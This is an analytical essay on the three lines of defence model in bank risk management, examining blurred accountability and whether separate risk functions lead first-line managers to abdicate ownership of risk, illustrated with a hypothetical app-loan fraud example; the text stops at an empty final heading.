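# Blurred accountability and the first line's abdication of risk ownership under the three lines of defence

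## The three lines of defence and who is meant to own a risk

The three lines of defence is a scheme for dividing the work of managing risk inside a firm. The first line is the managers and staff who run the business and take its risks. The second line is the risk management and compliance staff who advise, monitor and challenge those managers. The third line is internal audit, which checks the other two and reports to the board of directors. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), an international professional association, published the best-known version in *The Three Lines of Defense in Effective Risk Management and Control* (2013) and revised it in 2020 as the *Three Lines Model*. Arndorfer and Minto (2015), in *The “four lines of defence model” for financial institutions*, call the scheme the most common benchmark for assigning control and risk duties within an organisation.

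### One loan through the three lines

Suppose a bank plans a new personal loan. Customers will apply through the bank's phone app, get an answer within minutes and borrow up to £10,000 without collateral. The head of consumer lending and her team design and sell the loan. They choose the interest rate, the target customers and the checks applicants must pass. They are also the first to face the loan's risks. Some borrowers will not repay, some applicants will use stolen identities, and the scoring software may fail on a busy day.

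Fraud using stolen identities is an operational risk, which in banking means the risk of loss from failed processes, people or systems, or from outside events. International guidance on operational risk comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets global standards for bank regulation. The current text is *Revisions to the principles for the sound management of operational risk* (2021), which the Committee has since restated in a draft chapter, *Operational risk* (2026). Under that guidance, the lending team assesses a new product's risks, and the controls against them, while planning it, and reviews them again after launch. For the app loan, the team might estimate the likely fraud losses, decide that a selfie and a scan of an identity card are enough of a check, and record the remaining risk.

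The bank's risk department does not report to the head of lending. The board has already approved a risk appetite, the amount and kind of risk the bank is willing to take. Risk staff translate that appetite into limits for this loan, perhaps a ceiling on total lending and a maximum fraud loss per million pounds lent, and the board approves the limits. Risk staff then question the lending team's assessment, asking, for example, why fraud should run at the same rate as in the branches when no employee ever meets the applicant. The Basel Committee expects the second line to form its own view of the risk, keep evidence that it challenged the business, make sure legal, compliance, finance and technology staff take part where appropriate, and monitor whether the lending team puts the promised controls in place.

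Some time after the launch, internal auditors review the whole arrangement for the loan, including the risk department's work. They check whether the lending team assessed the loan properly, whether the risk department was independent enough to challenge that assessment, and whether managers fixed the faults that earlier reviews had found.

The board hears about the loan from all three lines. The business reports its results, and the risks behind them, through the chief executive. The chief risk officer, who runs the risk department, tells the board's risk committee how the loan compares with its limits. The head of internal audit reports the auditors' findings to the board's audit committee. Zhivitskaya (2015), in *The practice of Risk Oversight since the Global Financial Crisis*, a doctoral thesis based on interviews and fieldwork in London financial firms, found that this pairing of lines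 and committees was usual. The board, which is not itself a line, delegates the running of the bank to management and oversees all three lines.

Of the three lines, only the third, internal audit, is outside management. A chief risk officer, in the second line, may have direct access to the board, and some regulators require it, but the IIA still counts second-line staff as part of management and "never fully independent" of it.

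### Ownership, responsibility and accountability

People use several of this field's terms interchangeably in everyday speech, but much of the dispute over the three lines depends on the differences between them.

Risk ownership is the duty to identify a risk, decide what to do about it and bear the consequences of that decision. For example, the head of consumer lending owns the fraud risk on the app loan. She has to notice the risk and choose between a strict identity check, which will drive some honest customers away, and a quick one, which will let more fraudsters in. The losses come out of her unit's results.

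Responsibility is narrower. It is the duty to do a task, and people can share it or hand it on. The head of lending can make an analyst responsible for compiling the weekly fraud figures. The risk department is responsible for monitoring those figures against the limit.

A person is accountable for an outcome if they must explain it and the firm can sanction them for it. If fraud losses are four times the estimate, somebody has to tell the board why, and may lose a bonus or a job. Delegating the weekly figures to an analyst does not transfer that accountability. The Basel Committee's *Corporate governance* (2026), another draft chapter of its guidance, advises boards to spell out the possible consequences for senior managers, including dismissal. However, someone can own a risk on paper without being accountable for it in practice. A bank may list the head of lending as the owner of fraud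 risk in its register but have no practice of holding her to account for losses.

Challenge is the second line's questioning of a first-line decision, with or without the power to stop it. Firms differ on whether the second line has that power. If risk staff can only object, the head of lending can hear them out and still launch the product, and the decision is hers. If they hold a veto, they share in the decision, and after a bad outcome she can point out that they agreed. The Basel Committee, in its passage on new products, asks the second line to challenge the first line's assessment and does not mention a veto.

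Assurance is an independent opinion on whether the bank manages its risks as it claims to. The auditors give it when they report that the identity check works as described, or that it doesn't. To keep that opinion independent, an auditor who recently ran or designed the identity check should not give assurance on it, and under the 2020 model another qualified person has to. The IIA also uses "assurance" more loosely, for managers' own statements about their risks, but ranks internal audit's opinion as the most objective.

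### Who owns the risk in the model's own texts

On paper, the first line owns the risk. In 2013 the IIA wrote that "operational managers own and manage risks", and in its summary chart it labelled the first line "Risk Owners/Managers". The same managers identify, assess and reduce the risks, and correct the controls that fail. The second line "assists risk owners". The IIA gives operational managers this role because controls are built into the systems and processes they direct. Arndorfer and Minto add that people who handle individual transactions every day know the workflow and can spot a weakness early. In the loan example, the lending team will see a run of odd applications from one postcode well before the risk department sees it in the monthly figures.

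In its 2020 revision, the IIA no longer calls first-line managers owners of risk. It says instead that "responsibility for managing risk remains a part of first line roles", and repeats the point for regulated banks, where the law may require a second line with its own reporting line to the board. It uses the word "accountability" for the board, internal audit and some second-line reporting lines, but only "responsibility" for first-line managers. It also treats the lines as roles rather than departments, so a team or even one person may hold both first-line and second-line duties. A firm that followed this text alone would know that its lending managers must manage fraud risk, but would have to work out for itself which of them answers for the losses.

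The Basel Committee is stricter. Its corporate governance chapter gives the business line "ownership" of risk, and states that business units "are responsible and accountable for the ongoing management of such risks". Under its operational risk guidance, the first line's duties are to identify the risks in its own unit and judge how serious they are, set up and test controls, keep within the bank's stated appetite, and report any risk that remains after controls. It must also report when it lacks the staff, tools or training to do these things, which removes a common excuse for not doing them. If a unit contains both first-line and second-line functions, the bank should document the duties of each.

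Both bodies also anticipated how the division of work might go wrong. The IIA warned in 2013 that dealings between risk and control groups could decline into "an ongoing debate about whose job it is" to do particular tasks. In the Basel governance chapter, the risk function has the job of persuading business managers to assess risks critically "rather than relying only on surveillance conducted by the risk management function". Relying only on that surveillance comes close to abdication, in which a first-line manager who owns a risk leaves it to the second or third line. The head of lending abdicates if she launches the app loan without thinking about stolen identities because she assumes the risk department will catch the problem. By the standard of every text quoted here, she has failed at her job. A critic who finds such managers has therefore found people departing from the model, and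 must argue separately that the model encourages them to do so.

These texts are guidance. The IIA strongly recommended its 2013 paper but did not require members to follow it. The Basel Committee's *Consolidated guidelines and sound practices* (2026), a consultation paper, explains that the Committee's decisions have no legal force until national authorities write them into their own rules. It also describes the 2026 chapters as a compilation of existing guidance with no new expectations for banks. Some regulators write the division of ownership into their rulebooks. The Central Bank of Bahrain, for example, makes a bank's business units "responsible and accountable" for identifying, assessing and controlling the risks of their business, within limits the bank assigns.

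The term "line of defence" is still ambiguous in a way that affects how much care a manager thinks she needs to take. In ordinary language, a line of defence is something to fall back on. Arndorfer and Minto use this sense when they say that the second line becomes important if first-line controls are absent or stop working. Zhivitskaya found it in the large audit firms' diagrams, which show each line catching what the previous one missed. The IIA rejected this reading in 2020, saying that the numbers do not imply a sequence and that all the roles operate at once. On the IIA's reading, the risk department's work runs alongside the lending team's and never replaces it, whereas on the fallback reading the lending team can expect the risk department to catch what it misses.

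### Origins and adoption

Nobody has established where the model came from. Zhivitskaya looked into suggestions of a military or sporting origin but could confirm neither. In 1999 the Basel Committee described the same idea without using the name, listing forms of oversight that every bank should have, including direct supervision within business areas and independent risk and audit functions. The name appears in 2003, when the Financial Services Authority, then the UK's financial regulator, reported that a number of firms had adopted a "three lines of defence" approach, with business managers first, risk functions second and internal audit third. Firms apparently adopted the approach before the regulator asked them to. Some consultants later claimed that the regulator had required it in 2003, but Zhivitskaya found no document to support them. Another 2003 paper, by the economist Roman Kräussl,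 sometimes appears in histories of the model, but its lines of defence were market discipline, supervision and surveillance of the financial system as a whole, not parts of a firm.

The model became widely used only after the financial crisis of 2007–2008. One chairman of a bank's risk committee told Zhivitskaya that he had heard little of it until 2007 or 2008, after a dozen years in banking. After the crisis, regulators paid more attention to how banks organised risk work internally, and an official UK review in 2009 made separate board risk committees standard practice. The Basel Committee recommended the three lines in 2012, and the IIA published its paper the following year. The model remained popular despite early criticism. The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded in 2013 that it had failed partly because the lines were blurred, according to the IIA UK's *Risk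 management and internal audit*. When the IIA dropped "defense" from the name in 2020, its leaders explained that risk management "goes beyond mere defense", in a statement reproduced in the IIA Netherlands' *Important update Three Lines Model*.

Surveys have found high adoption of the model. *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022), which proposes the model for AI companies, reports the two largest surveys. In a 2015 survey of 14,518 internal audit professionals in 166 countries, 75% said their organisation followed the model as the IIA had set it out. In a 2021 survey of 415 heads of internal audit in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 88% said their organisation had implemented it, and the figure was 96% among financial institutions. Industry surveys by the accounting firm EY, cited by Zhivitskaya, found formal adoption at 83% of asset managers in 2012 and 74% of insurers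 in 2015.

The figures probably overstate somewhat how widely the model is used. The 2015 survey left out respondents who did not know the model, so 75% is a share of those who did, and the share of all organisations is almost certainly lower. Both large surveys asked auditors, whose profession has its own line in the model, and organisations with no internal audit had nobody to respond. Organisations that report using the model also do not all mean the same thing by it. When Zhivitskaya compared the versions that the big audit firms were promoting, she found that PwC put human resources in the first line and KPMG put it in the second, and that compliance work appeared in both lines.

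More seriously, the surveys only record how firms are organised. A bank with a lending unit, a risk department and an audit team can honestly say it uses the model, even if its head of lending has never considered the risk of stolen identities. Schuett looked for high-quality studies of whether the model reduces risk and found none.

Critics of the model argue that business managers who work alongside risk specialists come to treat risk as the specialists' job, so the managers take less care and nobody is clearly accountable for a given risk. Some even argue that this makes the firm less safe than it would be with no separate risk functions.

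## The argument that separate risk functions weaken ownership

The UK's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards made this criticism bluntly in *Changing banking for good* (2013, para. 143). Parliament had appointed the Commission from its own members after the financial crisis and the Libor scandal, in which bank staff manipulated a benchmark interest rate. The Commission said that many banks had adopted the three lines of defence, with active encouragement from regulators, and that the system "appears to have promoted a wholly misplaced sense of security". It found that responsibilities had been "blurred" and accountability "diluted". Staff in risk, compliance and internal audit had lacked the status to challenge the front line effectively, and much of the work had become box-ticking, with people following processes instead of using judgement.

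The paragraph combines several problems that can occur separately. A board can take false comfort from a system even if everyone's duties are clear, and a risk officer can lack status even if no manager has ever tried to leave a risk to her. The other main critics give these problems different weight, and few of them say that managers stop caring about risk because it is someone else's job.

### What the critics complain about

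Unclear roles are the best documented of these problems. For *Risk Culture in Financial Organisations*, Power, Ashby and Palermo interviewed people at sixteen organisations, mainly banks, insurers and their advisers, in 2012 and 2013. They found tension and ambiguity between the first and second lines in every reform programme they looked at. One chief risk officer asked of her own job, "Am I the policeman, am I the friend, am I a critique?" Another interviewee asked who is held responsible when something goes wrong, and thought it might be the risk director, who sees little of the reward when things go well. Most interviewees were senior risk staff, so the study is better evidence of confusion in their own role than of what business managers believe.

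For *Blurred lines*, Soin, Varoutsa and Taylor did interview first-line staff, who made up nine of their nineteen interviewees in financial services. They also found that the responsibilities the model is meant to make clear are often blurred in practice. FMSB, a financial markets standards body that is trying to make the model work, has noticed the problem too. In *3 Lines Model and Risk Register* (2023), it warned firms to take care with "split lines", the in-between teams that some firms label 1.5 or 1B, because they can "dilute or fragment responsibility".

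The Parliamentary Commission did not say who had blurred responsibilities. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, the IIA's UK body, welcomed the report and took it as a criticism of banks for blurring the lines, which would mean the model itself was not at fault. But the Commission's wording also fits the view that the model inherently blurs responsibilities, because it gives several groups a part in the same risk.

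Pay is a separate problem from unclear ownership. Arndorfer and Minto list four weaknesses of the model in practice, and the first is that banks have rewarded first-line staff more for revenue and profit than for control. Their example is the Swiss bank UBS, whose investment bank built up large positions in securities backed by US mortgages. Controls were insufficient, and general reports to top management understated the true exposure. A trader whose bonus depends on revenue may know that a risk is his and take it anyway. Closing the bank's risk department would not change his bonus or his reason for taking the risk.

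Arndorfer and Minto's other three weaknesses concern the people who check the first line:

- Risk functions may lack independence. They report to the board on paper, but from day to day they deal mostly with senior management, and over time they may come to see things as the risk-takers do.
- They may also lack skill. Validating a complex model takes expertise, and the first line still offers higher pay and attracts more experienced people.
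- Internal auditors may misjudge where the serious risks lie, and so spend their time on the wrong areas. Their findings can also come too late. At UBS, auditors found control weaknesses at the mortgage desk but took months to finalise the report.

Arndorfer and Minto illustrate the lack of skill with the case of Jérôme Kerviel, a trader at the French bank Société Générale who held unauthorised speculative positions for more than a year. Back-office and risk control staff inquired several times into irregularities in his trades, but he gave them false answers and nobody pressed him hard enough. This was a serious failure of the second line, but it was not abdication by the first line, because Kerviel was hiding his risk from the control staff.

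The complaint about weak risk staff also raises a problem for the argument that separate risk functions weaken ownership. The obvious remedy for weak staff is to give them more skill, pay and standing. But if managers relax when experts are around, better experts might make them relax further, so fixing the weakness that Arndorfer and Minto describe could make abdication more likely.

The remaining complaint is that the model reassures people who ought to be worried. Davies and Zhivitskaya (2018), in *Three Lines of Defence*, ask whether the system provides "a false sense of security", and point out that its effectiveness is untested and that outsiders do little to validate firms' controls. Power and colleagues cite HBOS, a British bank that needed a bail-out despite having a central risk function and apparently strong risk governance. The case is good evidence that a bank with a risk function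 can still fail, but much weaker evidence that HBOS would have done better without one.

### Which critics say that managers stop caring

Writing about payment protection insurance and interest-rate products, which banks had mis-sold to customers, the Parliamentary Commission said that banks "appeared to outsource their responsibility to the regulator". It considered regulators complicit because they accepted narrow conformity to the rules as evidence of prudence. The behaviour it described is much the same as abdication between the lines, except that the responsibility goes to somebody outside the bank. That passage (paragraph 143) does not accuse managers of leaving risk to the risk department, and the Commission's remarks elsewhere on people who escaped blame are mostly about senior executives.

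Davies and Zhivitskaya write that "some argue" that diffusing responsibility for risk reduces accountability and effectiveness. They ask whether the three lines of defence model needs rethinking or whether firms could enhance it. The argument they report is about responsibility spreading over many people, which can happen without any manager abdicating it.

Arndorfer and Minto do not list abdication of risk ownership among the four weaknesses they identify. They do say that the three lines "might indeed have exacerbated" weaknesses in corporate governance, especially in regulated sectors such as banking, but they attribute this to a general-purpose model fitting banks poorly. They propose adding a fourth line made up of external auditors and supervisors, which they would be unlikely to recommend if they thought extra checkers made managers careless.

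The closest thing to a direct statement of abdication comes from a chief risk officer whom Power and colleagues interviewed. The officer said people in the business often react with "Oh we can relax now because they're going to take it on." This is the mechanism the argument describes, but "they" are local risk champions, ordinary business staff asked to help embed risk management among their colleagues, rather than the second line. The remark is also one risk officer's account of what other people think. If a colleague with a part-time risk role can have this effect, a whole department might too, though a department is more distant from the business staff.

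A similar problem arose at an insurer in the same study, where one participant recalled a history of people refusing accountability for anything until "absolutely everybody else had already signed off". The researchers trace this to a strong desire for consensus, which could produce the same habit at an insurer with no second line.

Power and colleagues also studied an airline for comparison. Staff there hardly mentioned lines of defence, because safety was already an operational priority. The researchers infer that the model is "symptomatic of some kind of risk culture failure" and of a style of regulation that values independence over knowledge and relationships. If they are right, firms adopt the three lines partly because ownership is already weak, and critics who blame risk departments for weak ownership may have cause and effect reversed. The airline also had a safety department, which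 included several former pilots, and investigators who looked into reported events and recommended action. So specialists can exist alongside front-line staff who take safety seriously, at least in an industry where a pilot shares the consequences of an accident.

### The argument in four premises

None of these critics sets out the full argument that separate risk functions weaken ownership and make firms less safe. Assembled from their separate complaints, it goes like this:

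1. A firm creates specialist risk functions, separate from the managers who run the business.
2. As a result, either it becomes unclear who must deal with a given risk and answer for it, or managers conclude that the duty has moved to the specialists.
3. Managers therefore take less care, or more risk, than they would have done without the specialists.
4. The specialists do not make up the loss.

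Premise 1 is simply true of most large banks, and the dispute is over the other three.

Premise 2 combines two states of mind. When accountability is blurred, nobody can say who answers for the risk, whereas a manager who abdicates may be quite certain, wrongly, that the risk department does. The Bank of England, in its *BoE response to final report of Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards*, quoted a principle of the Commission's that connects blurred accountability with evasion: "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". But managers usually disown a risk after the loss, while premise 3 is about the care they take before it, and a manager who is evasive after a loss can still have been careful beforehand.

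Premise 3 compares the firm with a version of itself that has no specialists. Finding careless managers in banks with risk departments doesn't establish the premise, because those managers, like the trader with the revenue bonus, might have been just as careless without the departments. For ownership to weaken, managers must also have taken some care to begin with. The interviews by Soin and colleagues support the critics a little on this point, since many front-line staff said that risk management practices were in place before their institutions introduced the model. This makes a decline possible, but the interviews don't show that one happened.

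Premise 4 is about the total work done by managers and specialists. Even if managers do less, specialists may more than make up for it, depending on how good they are. The complaints about specialists' status, skill and independence therefore bear on this premise. They give a reason to think that nobody will catch what managers miss if managers abdicate, but no reason to think that managers do abdicate.

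### The weaker claim and the stronger claim

Critics of the model may be making either of two claims. The weaker claim, that separate risk functions reduce the first line's ownership of risk, follows from premises 1 to 3. Blurred accountability may be enough without premise 3, because owning a risk includes bearing the consequences of decisions about it, and a manager whom nobody can hold to account doesn't bear them. But if she remains just as careful, the firm has lost little.

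The stronger claim is that separate risk functions leave the firm less safe than it would be without them. The argument needs all four premises to support this claim, and an example with invented numbers shows how heavily the claim depends on premise 4. Suppose 100 fraudsters apply for the bank's app loan. Without a risk department to rely on, the lending team would stop 80 and let 20 through. With a risk department behind it, the team relaxes and stops only 60, which leaves 40 for the department to catch.

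| Fraudsters the risk department catches, out of 40 | Fraudsters who get a loan | Compared with having no risk department |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | Safer |
| 20 | 20 | The same |
| 10 | 30 | Less safe |

The weaker claim is true in every row, because the lending team is doing less than it would have done alone. The stronger claim is true only in the last. More generally, let *a* be the share of fraudsters the team would stop alone, *b* the share it stops with a risk department behind it, and *r* the share of the remainder that the department catches. The bank is less safe with the department when

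(1 − *b*)(1 − *r*) > 1 − *a*.

With the numbers above, that happens when *r* is below one half. It is easy to overestimate *r*, because risk staff who work mainly from the lending team's own assessment will tend to miss the frauds that the team missed. The control staff at Société Générale were an extreme case, since they relied on explanations from the trader they were investigating.

False reassurance can make a firm less safe even without premises 2 and 3. Suppose 100 fraudsters apply for loans. The lending team, as careful as ever, stops 80, and the risk department catches 10 of the other 20, so 10 get through. Reassured by its three lines, the board allows the bank to lend three times as much. If fraudulent applications triple as well, 30 fraudsters now get a loan, more than the 20 who would have got one without a risk department at the original level of lending. So despite its name,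 the stronger claim can be true when the weaker one is false. Evidence that banks with risk departments take more risk would not, by itself, show that their managers had given up ownership.

### Three managers

It can be hard to tell from a manager's behaviour whether she has given up ownership of a risk. For example, three managers at the same bank might each be planning a new loan.

Amira asks the risk department's fraud specialists whether a selfie and a scan of an identity card are enough of a check. They advise her to add a short live video. She asks how many honest customers the video would put off, decides it is worth losing them, and writes down why. She has probably spent less time on fraud than she would have without the specialists, so a researcher who counted her hours would conclude that she was taking less care. But she noticed the risk and made the decision, and any losses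 will come out of her unit's results. She still owns the risk, and she has used the second line as intended. She would have come closer to abdicating if she had adopted the advice without asking about it, then told the board after a bad year that the specialists had chosen the check.

Tom launches his loan without thinking about stolen identities or asking anyone about them. This is abdication if he assumed that the risk department would catch the problem. If he instead believed that the payments team dealt with identity fraud, while the payments team believed that he did, the fault is blurred accountability. Or his bonus may depend on the number of loans he sells, and he would have ignored fraud even in a bank with no risk department. Premise 3 is then false of him, and the bank should look at his pay. An investigator who arrives after the losses will struggle to tell which explanation is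 right, because in every case Tom has good reason to say that he thought the risk department was handling it.

Suppose that the risk department can refuse a new loan. Helen submits twenty designs without sifting them, including several that she suspects are unsafe, because she loses nothing if a design is refused and an approval brings in revenue. She would readily agree that the fraud risk on her loans is hers. Yet the review creates moral hazard between the lines of defence, and she takes less care than she would if her designs went straight to customers.

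Premise 2 covers managers who are unsure whose duty a risk is and managers who think the duty has moved, but Helen is neither. To include her, the premise must also cover managers who know that the duty is theirs but can neglect it with little consequence because of the specialists. Telling Helen again that she owns the risk would not change her behaviour, since she already knows this. Charging her unit for each refusal might, although it could also discourage her from submitting designs that the risk department ought to see.

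## Blurred accountability

A bank can test whether accountability for a risk is blurred by asking several of its staff, before anything has gone wrong, who would answer for a fraud loss on the app loan. If they all name the head of consumer lending, accountability is clear, however many people work on fraud. If they name different people, and neither the bank's documents nor its past practice shows who is right, accountability is blurred. If the documents do show who is right, some staff are mistaken, and the bank can correct them.

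Shared responsibility need not blur accountability. An analyst in the lending team and another in the risk department can both watch the weekly fraud figures while everyone knows that the head of lending answers for the losses. Even two co-heads can be jointly accountable if both know it and the bank can sanction both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) distinguishes shared responsibility, which attaches to individuals, from collective responsibility, which attaches to the group. When a regulator fines a bank, it holds the group responsible, and the fine alone doesn't settle which staff should answer for the failure.

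Accountability can stay clear when work is delegated. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards wanted one senior person to keep each key responsibility even after delegating the work or deciding jointly with others. Delegation blurs accountability when people disagree about what was delegated. If the head of lending asks a colleague to "look after fraud", she may mean only the weekly figures, while he may think she means the whole risk.

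A bank may also have a risk that it never assigned to anyone. Suppose it starts selling the loan through a price-comparison website, and nobody's duties cover fraud by the website's staff. Clearly, nobody is accountable for that fraud, and the bank can fix the problem by assigning the risk to someone. When accountability is blurred, there are several possible owners, and the bank has to choose between them. After a loss, the two problems can look identical because in both cases everyone says the risk belonged to someone else.

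### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called the general form of this difficulty the problem of many hands. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, Thompson (1980) observed that many officials contribute in many ways to a government decision, so it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible for it. He rejected the two usual answers, which are to blame whoever is at the top or to blame the organisation as a whole. A leader who "takes responsibility" often suffers few consequences, and the search for others who were responsible then stops. Blaming only the organisation treats its members as all equally guilty or all equally innocent, whatever each did.

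Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, prefers to judge each person's own part, using two tests: whether the person's acts or omissions helped to cause the outcome, and whether the person acted without ignorance or compulsion. He uses the tests to reject some common excuses, such as "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If that excused one official, it would excuse all the others too, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance excuses people only if it is neither deliberate nor negligent. An executive can be responsible for a mistake she didn't foresee if she should have known that mistakes of that kind were likely, for example because her staff had strong incentives to finish quickly.

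He also advises investigators to describe the failure narrowly. It may be impossible to find one person who caused the environmental damage from the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico, but much easier to find who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. Even so, he accepts that the harm may be greater than all that individuals can fairly be blamed for.

Thompson (2014) argues in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* that the people accountable for an outcome should be those who contributed to it. A bank can make accountability clear without meeting this standard. For example, it can decide in advance that the head of lending is accountable for fraud, even though thirty other people affect how much fraud there is. Everyone then knows who will answer to the board for a loss, but not how much of it is her fault.

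### Executives who pleaded ignorance

Senior bankers made excuses of this kind to the Parliamentary Commission, according to paragraph 105 of its report. Their main excuse was ignorance, which the Commission thought was "not always accidental". An "accountability firewall" separated executives from misconduct lower down, and the executives knew that nobody would punish them for what they could not see, "and promptly donned the blindfolds". Those who couldn't claim ignorance said that everyone had been party to the decision, so no individual was to blame. The Commission called this the *Murder on the Orient Express* defence, after the Agatha Christie novel in which the suspects commit the murder together.

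Only the second excuse is a claim that accountability was blurred. An executive who pleads ignorance may agree that he ran the division where the misconduct took place. Everyone knows he was in charge, but he escapes sanction because he did not know about the misconduct. Under Thompson's tests, he would have no excuse if he had chosen not to know.

The paragraph is also about executives and the staff beneath them, not the boundary between business managers and risk specialists. A bank with no risk department could have the same problem. The paragraph still supports the critics in one respect, because it describes an effect on behaviour before any loss, with executives avoiding information that might later have made them answerable. However, the Commission inferred this motive from evidence it took after the scandals, when executives had good reason to understate how much they had known.

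### What was unclear, and to whom

Researchers have found much confusion inside financial firms, though not always about who would answer for a loss. Zhivitskaya spent 17 weeks inside an investment bank and an insurer in London. Her thesis draws on 61 interviews by one count and 67 by another, including 15 with non-executive directors, but her chapter on the three lines relies mainly on documents from regulators and consultants. The front-line employees she spoke to never called themselves the first line and often did not know what the term meant, although staff in the second and third lines all used it. This is weak evidence of blurred accountability, since a trader who has never heard of the three lines may still know that he is accountable for his losses.

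The confusion about the second line matters more. Zhivitskaya found most disagreement over whether risk staff should take part in decisions, for example by approving each significant transaction, or oversee them from a distance, much as auditors do. At the insurer, a second-line manager described telling business units where to improve and then checking whether "they do their next homework better". The investment bank wanted a partnership and placed some of its risk managers on the trading floor. Its central risk managers were also supposed to spend time there every week, but most interviewees said these managers did not always do so. A risk manager who helps to shape a trade shares in the decision, as does one who can veto it. It is harder to say this of a risk manager who only reviews the traders' work.

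Risk staff at the insurer disagreed about whether their pay should depend on the results of the decisions they reviewed. Bonuses in the first and second lines had depended partly on the company's performance. A new chief risk officer ended this for the second line because he thought it gave risk staff a conflict of interest. One senior colleague objected that this misrepresented the job. He thought he was helping the company earn a better return by challenging proposals, and that his pay should reflect this.

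Job titles add to the confusion. Zhivitskaya notes that "compliance" can mean the employee who checks a new client's form, which is first-line work, or the head of compliance who oversees the policy, which is second-line work. A manager who says compliance approved something could mean either. Non-executive directors were also unsure whom they answered to. Some thought the board's risk committee answered to the board alone, while others felt directly answerable to regulators or investors.

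Mabwe, Ring and Webb (2017), in *Operational risk and the three lines of defence in UK financial institutions*, found no common understanding of the model, and concluded that this led to duplicated roles and gaps in coverage. They also found separate lines, labelled 1a and 1b, within the first line. Differences between banks, such as where they put compliance, would not matter much if each bank's staff knew who was responsible for what. Duplication and gaps are more serious because two teams that both check identities can each blame the other, and a risk that neither team checks may go unnoticed until there is a loss. Mabwe and colleagues recommend formally revising the model and organising it around roles and functions, to make responsibility for operational risk clearer.

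Soin and colleagues interviewed nineteen people, all from the first or second line, and also heard that front-line staff did not really think of themselves as the first line. Several interviewees called interpretations of the model "fluid" and "messy". They were unsure how risk staff working within the first line could stay independent while the business pursued its commercial aims. This was difficult partly because the two lines had unequal knowledge, and partly because the front line had more power, as people saw it as bringing in the revenue. A risk officer may therefore have a formal say in a decision but too little knowledge or influence to change it, which makes it hard to decide what she should answer for. The sample was small and included no auditors, so the study is informative only about the boundary between business and risk staff.

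Most of this evidence is about roles, not accountability. People who disagree about who should approve a trade can still agree about who would lose their job if it failed.

### One failed check and three explanations

Suppose the identity check on the app loan compares each applicant's selfie with the photograph on an identity card. In March a risk officer approves the design. In April an internal auditor tests a sample of applications and reports that the check works. In June the bank's technology team installs an update from the software supplier, and the check starts accepting almost any face. By September, fraudsters have borrowed £2 million.

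The head of lending says that the risk officer approved the check and that his department watched the fraud figures every week. Because it raised no concerns, she assumed that nothing was wrong. The risk officer says that he approved a design, that the software that failed was not what he saw in March, and that running controls is the first line's job. The auditor says that her opinion covered the check as it was in April, and that she could not assess a control independently if she helped to run it. All these statements are true, and each explanation fits the three lines model.

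Thompson's advice to describe the failure narrowly helps here. Asking who is responsible for the £2 million brings in all three of them, as well as the supplier and the technology team. A more useful question is who had to make sure that someone retested the check after the update. That was probably not the auditor's job, unless her audit plan required a test after every change. For the others, the answer depends on what the bank had written down.

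| Written allocation | Does it settle who answers? |
|---|---|
| "The first line owns risk, the second line oversees it and the third line provides assurance." | No. Lending and technology may both count as first line, and overseeing the risk could include noticing the update. |
| "Lending, risk and audit share responsibility for preventing fraud." | No. Each can point to the other two. |
| "Technology runs the check, risk reviews fraud figures weekly and audit tests the check once a year." | No. All of them may have done their tasks, and nobody has the task of retesting after an update. |
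| "The head of consumer lending answers to the chief executive for fraud losses on app loans. She must have the identity check retested before any software change goes live. Approval by risk or audit does not alter this." | Yes. The head of lending answers for it. |

The wording makes clear who is accountable if it names a person instead of a line and rules out the excuse that someone else approved the check. The head of lending can still ask the technology team to do the retesting. If the risk officer saw fraud rising in July and ignored it, the bank can sanction him for that and still hold her accountable.

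However, a clear allocation can be unfair. If the technology team can install updates without telling the head of lending, the bank may punish her for something she didn't know about and couldn't prevent. She might have a good excuse under Thompson's tests, although the bank could reply that she should have expected updates to break such checks sometimes. To make the allocation reasonable, the bank should also let her block an update until someone has tested it.

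### Were roles any clearer before the model?

A defender of the three lines can reply that unclear roles are much older than the model. Thompson described the problem of many hands more than twenty years before the UK regulator reported that firms were using three lines of defence. Zhivitskaya could not tell whether the model had changed how firms manage risk or mostly repackaged structures they already had. The defender can add that the model at least lets a bank ask which line should have retested the identity check, and that a bank without the labels might be just as confused but less likely to notice.

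Thompson's remedy gives the defender some support, since he proposes creating more hands "with more precisely defined responsibilities". But he warns that adding levels of oversight tends to duplicate work and recreate the original problem, and raises the question of who will oversee the overseers. Before the Gulf oil spill, several agencies oversaw drilling but none had overall authority, which he thinks probably contributed to the disaster.

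His solution is to give overseers a different job from the people they oversee. For example, he favours a board that would choose which credit rating agency assesses a new bond but would not review the ratings itself. A risk department that sets a fraud limit and confirms someone has retested the check would fit this pattern better than one that repeats the lending team's assessment and approves the result. But the Basel Committee wants the second line to form its own view of a risk. That requires some repetition, so a bank may have to accept a little blurring to get a useful second opinion.

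The field studies can't show whether roles were clearer before the model, because they don't compare firms before and after adopting it. But they cast doubt on the claim that the model makes the question easier to ask, because front-line staff, who most need to ask it, tend not to use the model's terms.

Separate risk functions do seem to add some confusion of their own, which gives the critics' second premise modest support. Zhivitskaya found the most disagreement over whether a risk officer who approves a decision shares in it, a dispute that can only arise in a bank that has risk officers. The confusion need not get worse over time. Soin and colleagues found that firms using the model were encouraging front-line staff to take greater ownership of risk. However, the firms had also capped bonuses and made it possible to claw them back after losses, so the model may have contributed little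 to this change.

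## Abdication: when managers leave risk to the specialists

A risk can have a clear owner who does nothing about it. If the head of consumer lending leaves fraud on the app loan to the risk department, she has abdicated, even though the bank's documents name her as the risk's owner and all her colleagues know she is accountable for it.

The best sign of abdication is a decision that nobody in the first line made, such as how strict the identity check should be. An investigator who finds such a gap still has to rule out other explanations.

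The head of lending may want to test the identity check but be unable to because she has no budget, no data on rejected applications or no training in fraud. If so, there should be some record of her asking for help, since business units should report such gaps under Basel guidance.

She may also have knowingly taken too much risk. In that case, she read the fraud figures, saw that they were over the limit and made a bad decision to carry on because the loans were profitable.

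Or the specialists may have taken over the manager's work. The risk department might rewrite the lending team's fraud assessment one year because it is poor, then keep writing it until nobody in lending remembers how. The head of lending may even have objected at first. She abdicates only if she also lets the risk department make the decisions.

### What supervisors have found

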